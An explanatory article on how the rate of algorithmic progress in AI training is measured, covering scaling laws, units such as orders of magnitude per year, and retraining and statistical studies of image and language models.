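# Algorithmic progress rates in AI: orders of magnitude per year and transfer between domains

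## Algorithmic progress and its unit, the order of magnitude per year

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train an AI system to a given level of performance. Suppose a developer needs 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model of a certain quality, and a year later another developer trains an equally good one with a quarter as many. In the sense used in this literature, algorithms have become four times as efficient in a year. The reduction may come from better network design, training procedures or training data. Because data counts, some authors prefer the term "software progress".

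The idea comes from older computer science, where people judge a sorting algorithm by the number of operations it needs to sort a list. Training a neural network has no such exact finishing point, so Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the score of a well-known older model as the finishing point and counted the operations that newer models needed to match it. Most later studies use some version of this definition.

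Forecasters want to know the rate of algorithmic progress because it helps them predict when a given capability will become affordable. Regulators who rely on compute thresholds need it too. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a limit on training compute has to come down as dangerous models take less compute to train, and it cites estimates of progress ranging from 3× to 60× a year. To keep covering the same models, a threshold would have to fall tenfold about every two years at 3× a year, or about every seven months at 60×.

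### Training compute and scaling laws

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that the hardware carries out during training. For a language model, this is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, lists a small vision network from 2010 at 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP and estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

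A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data or compute. The best-known one for language models, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla, has this form:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that remains at any scale, and the two fractions are the errors from having a finite model and a finite body of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the fitted constants as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

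Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. With those values, the two fractions add up to 0.25. Ten times the compute, with parameters and training tokens each growing about 3.2-fold, lowers the sum to 0.17, and another factor of ten lowers it to 0.12. Each tenfold increase thus removes about 30% of the error that more scale could still remove. Because equal ratios of compute produce roughly equal proportional improvements, researchers measure compute in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, and the speed of algorithmic progress in OOM per year.

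### How a better method shifts the curve

An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates defines the main terms using a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Models that share a training recipe should fall near a rising straight line. A better method shifts the line to the left, so that every level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift gives the compute efficiency gain, which is the factor by which the new method cuts the training compute needed to match the old one. Some papers call it the compute-equivalent gain. With a gain of 4, a developer can match the old result with a quarter of the compute, or use the same compute to train a model that would have needed four times as much under the old method.

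Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute efficiency gain since a reference year. A run of 10^25 FLOP, with methods four times as efficient as those of the reference year, counts as 4 × 10^25 effective FLOP. Hernandez and Brown illustrated this by imagining the models of 2012 scaled up until they matched those of 2018, with more compute, more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The compute this would have taken is the effective compute of the 2018 models.

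The same picture in algebra comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*:

C = k × ln F + b

C is capability, F is training compute, k is the slope of the line and b is its height, which stands for the quality of the algorithms. If an old method has height b₁ and a new one b₂, with the same slope, both reach the same capability when

F₁ / F₂ = exp((b₂ − b₁) / k)

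and this ratio is the compute efficiency gain. A flat line (a small k) makes any given rise in b worth more, because extra compute would have been a poor way to get the same improvement.

Nobody observes b directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens the usual estimate to the Solow residual, the share of economic growth that economists credit to technology because capital and labour do not account for it. When capability rises by more than the growth in compute explains, researchers likewise credit the rest to algorithms. Any error in the compute figures or the slope therefore ends up in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress.

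The picture also assumes, for simplicity, that the lines are parallel, so that a method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which gains grow with training compute. If the lines are not parallel, the definition of progress is ambiguous. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) illustrates this with the years 2020 and 2024. Progress could mean how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, or how much less the 2024 methods need to match 2020 performance. These factors are equal if the lines are parallel, but the first is larger if the newer line is steeper.

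The estimated pace also depends on the performance level chosen. For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) showed in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that using an easy or a hard threshold can change the estimate by about a factor of ten. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so little of the improvement is attributed to algorithms. A hard threshold might be out of reach for early models with almost any amount of compute, in which case nearly all of the improvement looks algorithmic.

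### Converting between units

Authors state the same rate as a yearly factor, as OOM a year, as a growth rate in natural logarithms, or as a halving time, meaning the time in which the compute for a fixed performance falls by half. Let T be the halving time in months. The requirement halves 12 / T times in a year, so the yearly factor is

f = 2^(12 / T)

The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, which gives

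OOM a year = 0.301 × 12 / T

The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, so the same rate in natural-log points is 0.693 × 12 / T. One OOM equals 2.303 natural-log points.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given accuracy in image classification halves every nine months. That is 1.33 halvings a year, and each halving is 0.301 OOM, so the rate is 0.40 OOM a year. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Their 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months converts to 0.90 to 0.14 OOM a year, or 8× to 1.4×, with the shorter halving time giving the faster rate.

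| Halving time (months) | Yearly factor | OOM a year | Natural-log points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.4× | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 1.7× | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 2× | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 4× | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| 5.2 | 5× | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| 3.6 | 10× | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 64× | 1.81 | 4.16 |

Rates of progress are easy to misread because papers use both natural and base-10 logarithms and do not always specify which. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the nine-month halving as a progress rate of "0.92 per year". That is a natural-log rate, equivalent to 2.5× a year, but a reader who took it for OOM would get 8×. The problem is worse with two recent estimates for language models, which are almost the same number but represent rates that differ by about a factor of ten. Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 paper,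 divide a yearly rise in b of 0.297 by a slope of 0.168 and get 1.77 in natural logs, or about 6× a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gets 1.76 in base 10, or nearly 60× a year.

An annual percentage can describe either the growth in efficiency or the fall in compute needed, and the two differ. Erdil and Besiroglu express a 16-month halving time as efficiency growth of 68.2% a year, but the compute that a developer needs falls by only about 40% in that year. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) instead counts efficiency doublings a year, of which a nine-month halving time makes 1.33. Converting such figures to OOM a year makes them easy to compare. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a halving every eight months from Epoch AI (0.45 OOM a year), roughly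 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (0.60), and about 3× a year from a study of prices (0.48).

### Adding the growth of physical compute

Developers have also been using far more compute. The 5 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). That is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and using better chips. Epoch AI's earlier *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended a similar figure of 4× to 5× a year, and the institute's longer series shows growth of 4.4× a year since 2010.

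Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add when measured in orders of magnitude (OOM). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the compute needed to reach a given performance in text prediction halved about every eight months, a gain of 0.45 OOM a year. Adding 0.70 OOM a year for physical compute gives 1.15 OOM, or about 14-fold annual growth in effective compute. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research uses almost the same total, about 15× or 1.2 OOM for a year of overall progress, in its essay *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*

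Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, and got 7.5 million. Ho and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, did the same calculation for language models from 2014 to 2023. They multiplied about a million-fold growth in physical compute by a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, and got 22 billion. That is 10.3 orders of magnitude, of which 6.0 came from physical compute.

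The 22,000 figure is less reliable than the million. It comes from compounding a fitted yearly rate over nine years, and the largest savings directly observable in that dataset were below 10,000×. Also, a method that saves compute at today's scale may have saved little or nothing at the scale of 2014.

### What a quoted rate covers

Rates of algorithmic progress measure different things, and some of the widest disagreements in the literature shrink when only rates that measure the same thing are compared.

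Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress concerns capabilities that no model has yet reached, and what better algorithms add there. MIRI's 60× is a catch-up rate: it tracks, for each level of capability, the cheapest model so far to reach that level. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows how far apart the two can be. Over the period of that study, compute at the frontier grew close to 5,000-fold, and algorithmic improvements that all developers shared raised efficiency by 7.5×. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000×. (All three are totals for the period, not yearly rates.)

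Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, accounts for some of the gap. It makes an existing level of capability much cheaper to reach but, as the essay in Epoch AI's newsletter notes, does not let a developer exceed that level on the same budget as the large model. The catch-up rate is the right number for estimating how soon many groups will be able to copy today's best model, but not for estimating when a new capability will first appear.

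Hernandez and Brown expected the difference to be in the opposite direction. They thought that the largest reductions in compute happen before anyone can measure them, when a new method first makes a capability feasible. They guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, until it could play Go as well as DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody ran that experiment, whereas the figures from the "Secret Sauce" study come from existing models. But a catch-up measure necessarily leaves out the kind of progress they described.

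Pre-training is the main training run on a large body of data. Post-training covers the later stages, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, that shape the model for actual tasks. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only pre-training, so it excludes improvements in fine-tuning and techniques such as prompting a model to reason in steps. Some later estimates include part of the gains from post-training, but developers publish so little about the compute they spend on it that no one has measured a reliable trend. Since much of the ability of reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning, a pre-training rate probably misses a good part of recent progress.

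Training efficiency concerns the resources needed to produce a model, and inference efficiency concerns those needed to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts a saving in either as an efficiency gain. Hernandez and Brown concentrated on training because they cared more about which systems are possible than about the resources needed to run them. They also looked briefly at inference in image classification and found efficiency doubling times of 13 and 15 months, close to the 16 months they had found for training.

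Training efficiency and inference efficiency do not always improve together, because a developer can trade one for the other. A small model trained on far more text than its size calls for uses a lot of training compute for its quality but little compute to run. According to an estimate that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites, one to two orders of magnitude of extra training compute reduce inference compute by about one order of magnitude. Prices are an even less direct measure of training efficiency. The price of a fixed capability has fallen by 9× to 900× a year, depending on the benchmark and the level, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and commercial pricing.

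To forecast when developers will have a given amount of effective compute, a forecaster needs a baseline rate of algorithmic progress, because physical compute accounts for only part of the growth. Sometimes that rate comes from another field. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, for example, starts from a rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in computer vision to forecast far more general systems. The forecaster may then also need a domain transfer multiplier to correct for the difference between the fields.

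## Experiments that retrain old and new designs

The most direct way to measure a rate of algorithmic progress is to train an old design and a new one under the same conditions and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. Researchers can also put an old component back into a new design and measure how much more compute it then needs. Because an old design may need thousands of times as much compute to match a new one, researchers use small models and low target scores, then extrapolate to large models.

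### Retraining image models to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown ran the best-known early experiment on ImageNet, a benchmark on which a model has to classify photographs. Their target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the current wave of interest in neural networks. In their runs, AlexNet had the right answer among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. They took open-source copies of popular later designs, trained each from scratch with mostly standard settings, and stopped counting when it did as well as AlexNet. The compute is then

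FLOP per image × images per epoch × epochs needed

where an epoch is one pass through the training images.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, a rate of 0.23 OOM or 1.7× a year. Moore's law, taken as a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given an 11× gain over the same period.

The 44× is the product of 22 times fewer epochs and half the compute per epoch. Among earlier designs, GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet, but each epoch took 2.6 times as much compute, so it saved only 4.3× overall. The second version of ShuffleNet needed 4.5 times fewer epochs and 5.5 times less compute per epoch. Hernandez and Brown credit the savings to several ideas, including sparser connections, better control of the signals passing through the network, and automated search for good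 designs. Part of the saving came from using smaller networks. When they shrank ResNet-50, a larger design, to suit this fairly easy target, its efficiency improved by 2.1×.

The result also depends on training details that have little to do with new ideas. One is the learning rate, which sets how much the network adjusts at each step. The standard schedule cut it tenfold after 30 epochs, and many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4, although the final accuracy hardly changed. Another detail is how long AlexNet was trained. It had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and the last 28 added only 0.3 percentage points. If training had stopped at epoch 62, the measured gain would have been 30×, or about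 0.2 OOM a year.

Other choices lowered the estimate. Designers had tuned the newer models for final accuracy, not for reaching 79.1% quickly. The copy of AlexNet also had better initial settings than the original, which made the old design look more efficient than it was in 2012.

### The threshold problem

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time for five levels of ImageNet accuracy to show how much the choice of target matters. This time they counted only a model's first guess, a stricter measure by which AlexNet scores about 63%.

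| Accuracy (first guess) | Halving time (months) | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 0.47 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 0.54 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 0.68 |
| 88% | 0.67 | 5.4 |

The fastest rate is more than ten times the slowest, but nearly all of the spread comes from the last row. From 60% to 84% accuracy, the rate rises by a factor of only 1.4. The last row implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 250,000 a year, which is too fast to use in a forecast. The rate is this high because the target was set at the limit of what the best models could do, which older designs may be unable to reach.

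For targets well below the frontier, the choice therefore matters much less than a tenfold range suggests. Hernandez and Brown had made a similar check with the accuracy of ResNet-50, which has the right answer among its five best guesses for 92.9% of the images. The compute needed to reach that accuracy fell tenfold in four years, halving every 17 months, compared with every 16 months for AlexNet's accuracy.

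The threshold also cannot explain why the two studies disagree. At 60% accuracy, close to AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu get a halving time of 7.7 months, about half that of the retraining experiment. They used the originally published results, and they suspect that models retrained years later benefit unnoticed from better software. If so, retraining experiments tend to underestimate progress, because the old design performs better in the experiment than it did at the time.

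The scale of an experiment, like the choice of target, can decide which design looks better. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a 2022 experiment in which Andrej Karpathy added modern techniques to a 1989 network that read handwritten postal codes. With the same data and compute, the network's error rate fell by more than half. He also tried a miniature Vision Transformer, a type of network that does very well in large image models, but it performed poorly with so little compute.

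Ordinary algorithms can behave in the same way. A program whose running time grows in proportion to the length of its input may have a large fixed overhead that makes it slower on short inputs than a program whose running time grows with the square of the length. As inputs get longer, it becomes the faster of the two by a growing margin. If neural network designs behave like this, the compute efficiency gain from a new design depends on scale and can't be summarized by a single number.

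### Taking a modern language model apart

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this idea on language models. In 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from published results. The paper tries to reconstruct that total from individual innovations.

The experiments began with a small, up-to-date Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates each token in a passage directly to the others. The main design before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads tokens one at a time and carries a summary forward. The test model had 3.6 million parameters and was trained on web text, with 20 tokens per parameter. By the 6 × N × D rule, one training run took about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP.

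The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older version and tested several learning rates for each variant. They then compared how much compute the variants needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them reached.

| Newer component | Older component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling of signals) before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87× |
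| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters | Stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation | Standard layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

Together, the changes achieved less than even these modest separate gains imply. The researchers built a "Retro" Transformer with older versions of four components: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient. They measured a difference of 1.33× when they compared fitted curves and 2.7× when they compared individual training runs. They think this is because the parts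 of a modern model suit one another, so a single old part reduces efficiency more in a modern model than it did in an older one.

Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a total gain of only 6.28× at this scale in the first version of the paper, from November 2025. A November 2026 revision reports 7.9×, whereas multiplying the separate gains would predict 21.7×.

Some innovations are hard to test in tiny models, so the researchers took estimates from other studies. They allowed 2× for mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each token, 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 3× for better datasets. Multiplied by the 6.28×, these come to about 60×. That leaves a factor of more than 350 of the 22,000× unexplained.

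### Gains that grow with compute

The researchers next trained LSTMs and Transformers in eight sizes to see how the gap between them changed with scale. The Transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 11.2 million, with 40 training tokens per parameter. The largest Transformer run therefore used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP. For each design, the researchers subtracted 1.9 from the loss, which they treated as the part that scaling cannot remove, and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

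The Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew quickly with scale, from 6.28 times at a loss of 5.3 to 26 times at a loss of 4.4, which takes a Transformer roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The gap between the modern and Retro Transformers stayed almost the same at every size, as did the gap between models that used the two methods of adjusting parameters. Of the changes that the researchers tested at several scales, only the move from LSTM to Transformer brought a gain that clearly grew with scale.

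The second scale-dependent change on their list corrects how developers divided compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. According to later work that the paper cites, the earlier advice was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues used small models and did not count all the parameters.

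The Chinchilla formula shows why this mistake did more harm at larger scales. Its data term, B / D^β, falls only as the number of tokens D grows. Suppose a developer uses ten times as much compute. If parameters and tokens each grow 3.2-fold, the data term falls by 28%, with β at about 0.28. If the model instead grows 5.6-fold and the text only 1.8-fold, the data term falls by just 15%. After several such steps, the shortage of data accounts for most of the remaining error, and enlarging the model does little to reduce it.

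The researchers calculated this gain from the formula rather than measuring it. The two ways of dividing compute give about the same result near 10^20 FLOP. The Chinchilla proportions are 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers take as the 2023 compute frontier, and nearly 10 times as efficient at the 2025 frontier.

To get totals comparable with the 22,000×, the researchers extended their fitted curves to the compute of frontier models. The first version of the paper gives these figures, with orders of magnitude in brackets:

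| Source of the gain over an LSTM | At the 2023 frontier | At the 2025 frontier |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan proportions | 725× (2.9) | 846× (2.9) |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla proportions | 3.7× (0.6) | nearly 10× (1.0) |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× (0.4) | about 2.6× (0.4) |
| Total | 6,930× (3.8) | 21,400× (4.3) |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 91% of the 2025 total, measured in orders of magnitude (3.9 out of 4.3), to the two scale-dependent changes. The split between the two is less certain than their combined size, because the experiments compared LSTMs with Transformers that had a suitable amount of data, and the researchers then used the formula to calculate how much worse a Transformer with Kaplan proportions would have done. An error in the formula would alter the share attributed to each change but not their total.

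A gain of 6,930× over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023 is equivalent to 2.23× a year, or 0.35 OOM. Ho and colleagues had found 2.83× a year, or 0.45 OOM, which would give about 93,000× over eleven years. Their total of 22,000× is only 3.2 times as large as 6,930×, but it starts from 2014, so comparing the totals makes the two estimates look closer than they are.

The November 2026 revision lowers the total for 2023 to 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year (0.32 OOM), and puts the share of the scale-dependent changes at 88%. The gains measured in the small models rose slightly, from 6.28× to 7.9× and from 26× to 29×. The extrapolated total halved despite these increases because it depends mostly on how steeply the gain grows with compute.

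### Why the measured rate depends on compute growth

Two power laws are enough to show how progress can appear to continue after invention has stopped. Let F be training compute, and let the reducible loss be the part of the loss that more scale can still remove. For the old design it is a × F^(−p), and for the new one it is b × F^(−q). The new design has the steeper slope, so q is larger than p. An old model matches a new one when

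a × F_old^(−p) = b × F_new^(−q)

Solving for the compute that the old design needs gives

F_old = (a / b)^(1/p) × F_new^(q/p)

The compute efficiency gain, G, is therefore

G = F_old / F_new = (a / b)^(1/p) × F_new^(q/p − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the exponent q/p − 1 is zero and G is the same at every scale. If the new slope is steeper, G grows with the compute developers use. If that compute grows by a factor of g each year, G grows by a factor of g^(q/p − 1) each year, even without new inventions.

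*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that frontier compute grew 4.2× a year, and that the gain of a modern Transformer over an LSTM grew by about 63% a year along with it. The exponent q/p − 1 is therefore ln 1.63 / ln 4.2, or about 0.34, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 2.2. The underlying difference in slope is small. The paper gives the Transformer's exponent as 0.094, which implies about 0.070 for the LSTM.

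If developers kept the same Transformer design for four years while compute grew 4.2× a year, they would be using 311 times as much compute by the end. Algorithmic efficiency measured against an LSTM would rise sevenfold in that time. If compute only doubled each year, the apparent rate of progress would fall from 63% to about 27% a year, and with constant compute it would be zero.

The reference algorithm matters just as much. The paper treats mixture of experts as a constant 2× improvement on an ordinary Transformer. In a series of such models, each larger than the last, algorithmic efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers. A steady exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency could therefore come from one important invention in 2017 and growing budgets since then.

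The same reasoning explains part of the threshold problem. A more demanding target takes more compute to reach, so if the new design has the steeper slope, its advantage is larger at that target. In the LSTM experiments, lowering the target loss from 5.3 to 4.4 raised the measured gain from about 6× to 26×.

*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, compares the rate of algorithmic progress at growing compute with the rate at fixed compute. At the compute developers actually used, the gain between 2017 and 2025 was 21,400×, or 0.54 orders of magnitude a year (a doubling about every 7 months). With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain was 155×, or 0.27 orders of magnitude a year (a doubling about every 13 months). Most of the 155× comes from the Transformer, so the fixed-compute rate since its introduction would be much lower.

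The fixed-compute figure is uncertain. The discussion section of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports only 20× progress at 10^18 FLOP, compared with 32× over ten years from Moore's law. A total of 20× is hard to reconcile with the 26× gain the researchers measured for the Transformer at lower compute.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest run in the scaling experiments used about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, but the 2023 total is extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly five orders of magnitude more. Over that range, a small error in slope produces a large error in the result. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.075 instead of 0.070, the extrapolated gain would be about 2.6 times smaller.

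Earlier estimates allow a partial check of the extrapolation at an intermediate scale. At the compute of 2017, when the Transformer was introduced, the fitted curves give it a 91× advantage. According to the paper, Ho and colleagues had estimated 60× from published results, and another study had found 20× to 50× at around 10^19 FLOP. The extrapolated figure is thus in the right range but higher than both. The check doesn't cover the three orders of magnitude between 10^19 FLOP and the 2023 frontier, where nobody has trained a comparable LSTM.

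A sensitivity analysis in the revised version gives totals from 485× to 35,860×. The yearly rate, which is what a forecaster needs, is less uncertain. Over eleven years, the two ends correspond to 1.8× and 2.6× a year, or 0.24 and 0.41 OOM. The rate of 0.45 OOM from Ho and colleagues is just above this range.

Another objection is that the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but there is little published work on scaling LSTMs. The experiments used a single-layer LSTM at every size and left out variants developed after 2018. The team gave both designs the same amount of tuning, and chose a single layer because it did better than two at the largest and smallest sizes they tested. They also turned off dropout, a technique against overfitting that LSTMs usually need on small datasets, which lowered one LSTM's loss from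 6.5 to 5.9. Still, they acknowledge that better settings could reduce the gap or even change its slope. As a precedent, researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent unsuitable for Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that almost closed its gap with Adam.

The list of innovations is also incomplete. The experiments did not test different datasets, because losses measured on different datasets are hard to compare, and they did not cover post-training. Both omissions probably make the total too low, although some gains from better data may shrink in larger models.

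Forethought argues that the paper underestimates the role of scale. The largest gain that the paper treats as independent of scale is the 2× from mixture of experts. Two later studies cited in the essay found that this gain grows with compute. One estimated 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20. Replacing 2× with 7× would raise the 2023 total in the first version from 6,930× to about 24,000×, which would close the gap to the 22,000× and increase the scale-dependent share. But the two studies' estimates differ widely, so they are better evidence that the gain depends on scale than that the totals match.

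A gain over LSTMs at 10^22 FLOP may not matter in practice, because nobody would have trained an LSTM at that scale. Hernandez and Brown warned in 2020 that comparing a new method with a scaled-up old one can yield an astronomical number with little meaning, and they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute in such cases. The slope of the LSTM comparison is the useful part for forecasting, because it indicates how much of the past rate of progress came from growing compute budgets.

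### Training to a fixed loss

A different test is to fix the target and let people look for the fastest way to reach it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, entrants train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as they can on the same hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* states that algorithmic progress cut the training time for a similar target, the pre-training loss of GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 language model), by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 0.41 OOM, or about 2.5×, a year, which means training time halved every nine months.

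The 700× figure counts against the view that little besides scaling has happened since the Transformer, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and so the change from LSTMs contributes nothing to it. The later improvements in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* are much smaller. The gain over the Retro Transformer, combined with the estimates for mixture of experts and better datasets, is between 8× and 16×, before any correction to the balance between model size and data.

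Several differences could account for part of the gap. The 700× refers to training time, and some innovations save time without saving operations. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up a central step in the Transformer by making better use of the chip. People trying to reach one loss quickly can also tune everything to that goal, whereas OpenAI had other aims when it trained GPT-2. The 700× also includes three years of work after 2023, when the LSTM study's ablation estimates end. The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the figure does not refute the LSTM study, but it is a reason to doubt that progress at a fixed scale has been as slow as the ablations suggest.

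A fixed-loss contest can also understate progress, because its models are small and some methods help only large ones. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6× at 10^15 FLOP and, by extrapolation, more than 100× at 10^23. A contest at the smaller scale would have measured only the 6× advantage.

### Using the results when compute growth changes

These experiments matter most for forecasts in which compute growth slows or stops. A forecaster who combines the historical rate of algorithmic progress with a lower rate of compute growth assumes that the two are independent. If much of the historical progress came from larger training runs, algorithmic progress would slow too. With the exponent of 0.34 from the LSTM comparison, each order of magnitude of lost compute growth would also reduce the measured algorithmic gain by about a third of an order of magnitude.

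Forethought points out that past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rate, which suggests that progress will slow once compute stops growing. But larger training runs may reveal useful methods that didn't help at smaller scales. If compute stopped growing at a very high level, researchers might still have many such methods to find, and past rates would be a poor guide to how fast they would find them.

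The same uncertainty affects rules that limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement discussed in the essay sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3× a year. If most past gains required larger runs, a limit would slow that fall and remain effective for longer. Restricting algorithmic research while compute grows would be harder to maintain, because at a large enough scale even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, and researchers could hardly overlook that advantage.

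## Statistical models fitted to image and text results

Retraining old designs uses a lot of compute, which keeps the experiments small. Fitting a statistical model to results that developers have already published takes less compute. Two studies did this, one for image classification in 2022 and one for text prediction in 2024. Neither covers models from after 2023, but forecasters still use 0.4 orders of magnitude a year from the image study and 3× a year from the text study as default rates.

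### From published results to a yearly rate

Researchers begin by collecting published models. For each one they record the date, the score on a common benchmark and the scale of training, either as compute or as model size and amount of data. They then fit an equation that predicts the score from scale and date together. A bare version looks like this:

ln(error) = constant − a × ln(compute) − b × year

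The coefficient a measures how much the error falls as compute increases, and b measures how much it falls in a year at constant compute. A developer can therefore keep the error constant while reducing ln(compute) by b / a each year. This ratio is the rate of algorithmic progress in natural-log points per year, and the compute needed for a given error halves every 0.693 × a / b years.

Suppose a doubling of compute lowers the error by 5% and a year of better methods lowers it by 10%. The year is then worth about two doublings, or 4× the compute. If a doubling lowered the error by only 2.5%, the same year would be worth about four doublings, or 16×. So even if researchers measure the yearly improvement perfectly, a mistake in estimating the effect of compute can greatly change their estimate of the rate.

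The method draws on every model in the dataset, so nobody has to choose a single target score.

### Image classification

Erdil and Besiroglu extended an earlier dataset of 124 computer vision models tested on ImageNet. They calculated training compute, which most papers do not report, from the network's design and the number of passes through the data, or from the number of chips and the training time. They took at most three models from any one paper. They left out networks designed by automated search, because these probably scale differently.

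Their equation treats accuracy as the product of two limits, one from compute and one from data:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

P is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with its first guess. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, so a shortage of compute holds accuracy down however much data there is, and vice versa. (The full version adds a random error.) With the fitted coefficients,

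C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

Compute and image count are multiples of AlexNet's values, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP and 1.28 million images. For AlexNet, the year and logarithm terms are zero, so the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or 61% accuracy. The true figure is about 63%.

Each year of progress adds 0.159 to C. To get the same increase from compute alone, ln(compute) has to rise by 0.159 / 0.154 = 1.03, which means using 2.8 times as much compute. The halving time is then 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or about eight months, but the paper reports nine months (8.95).

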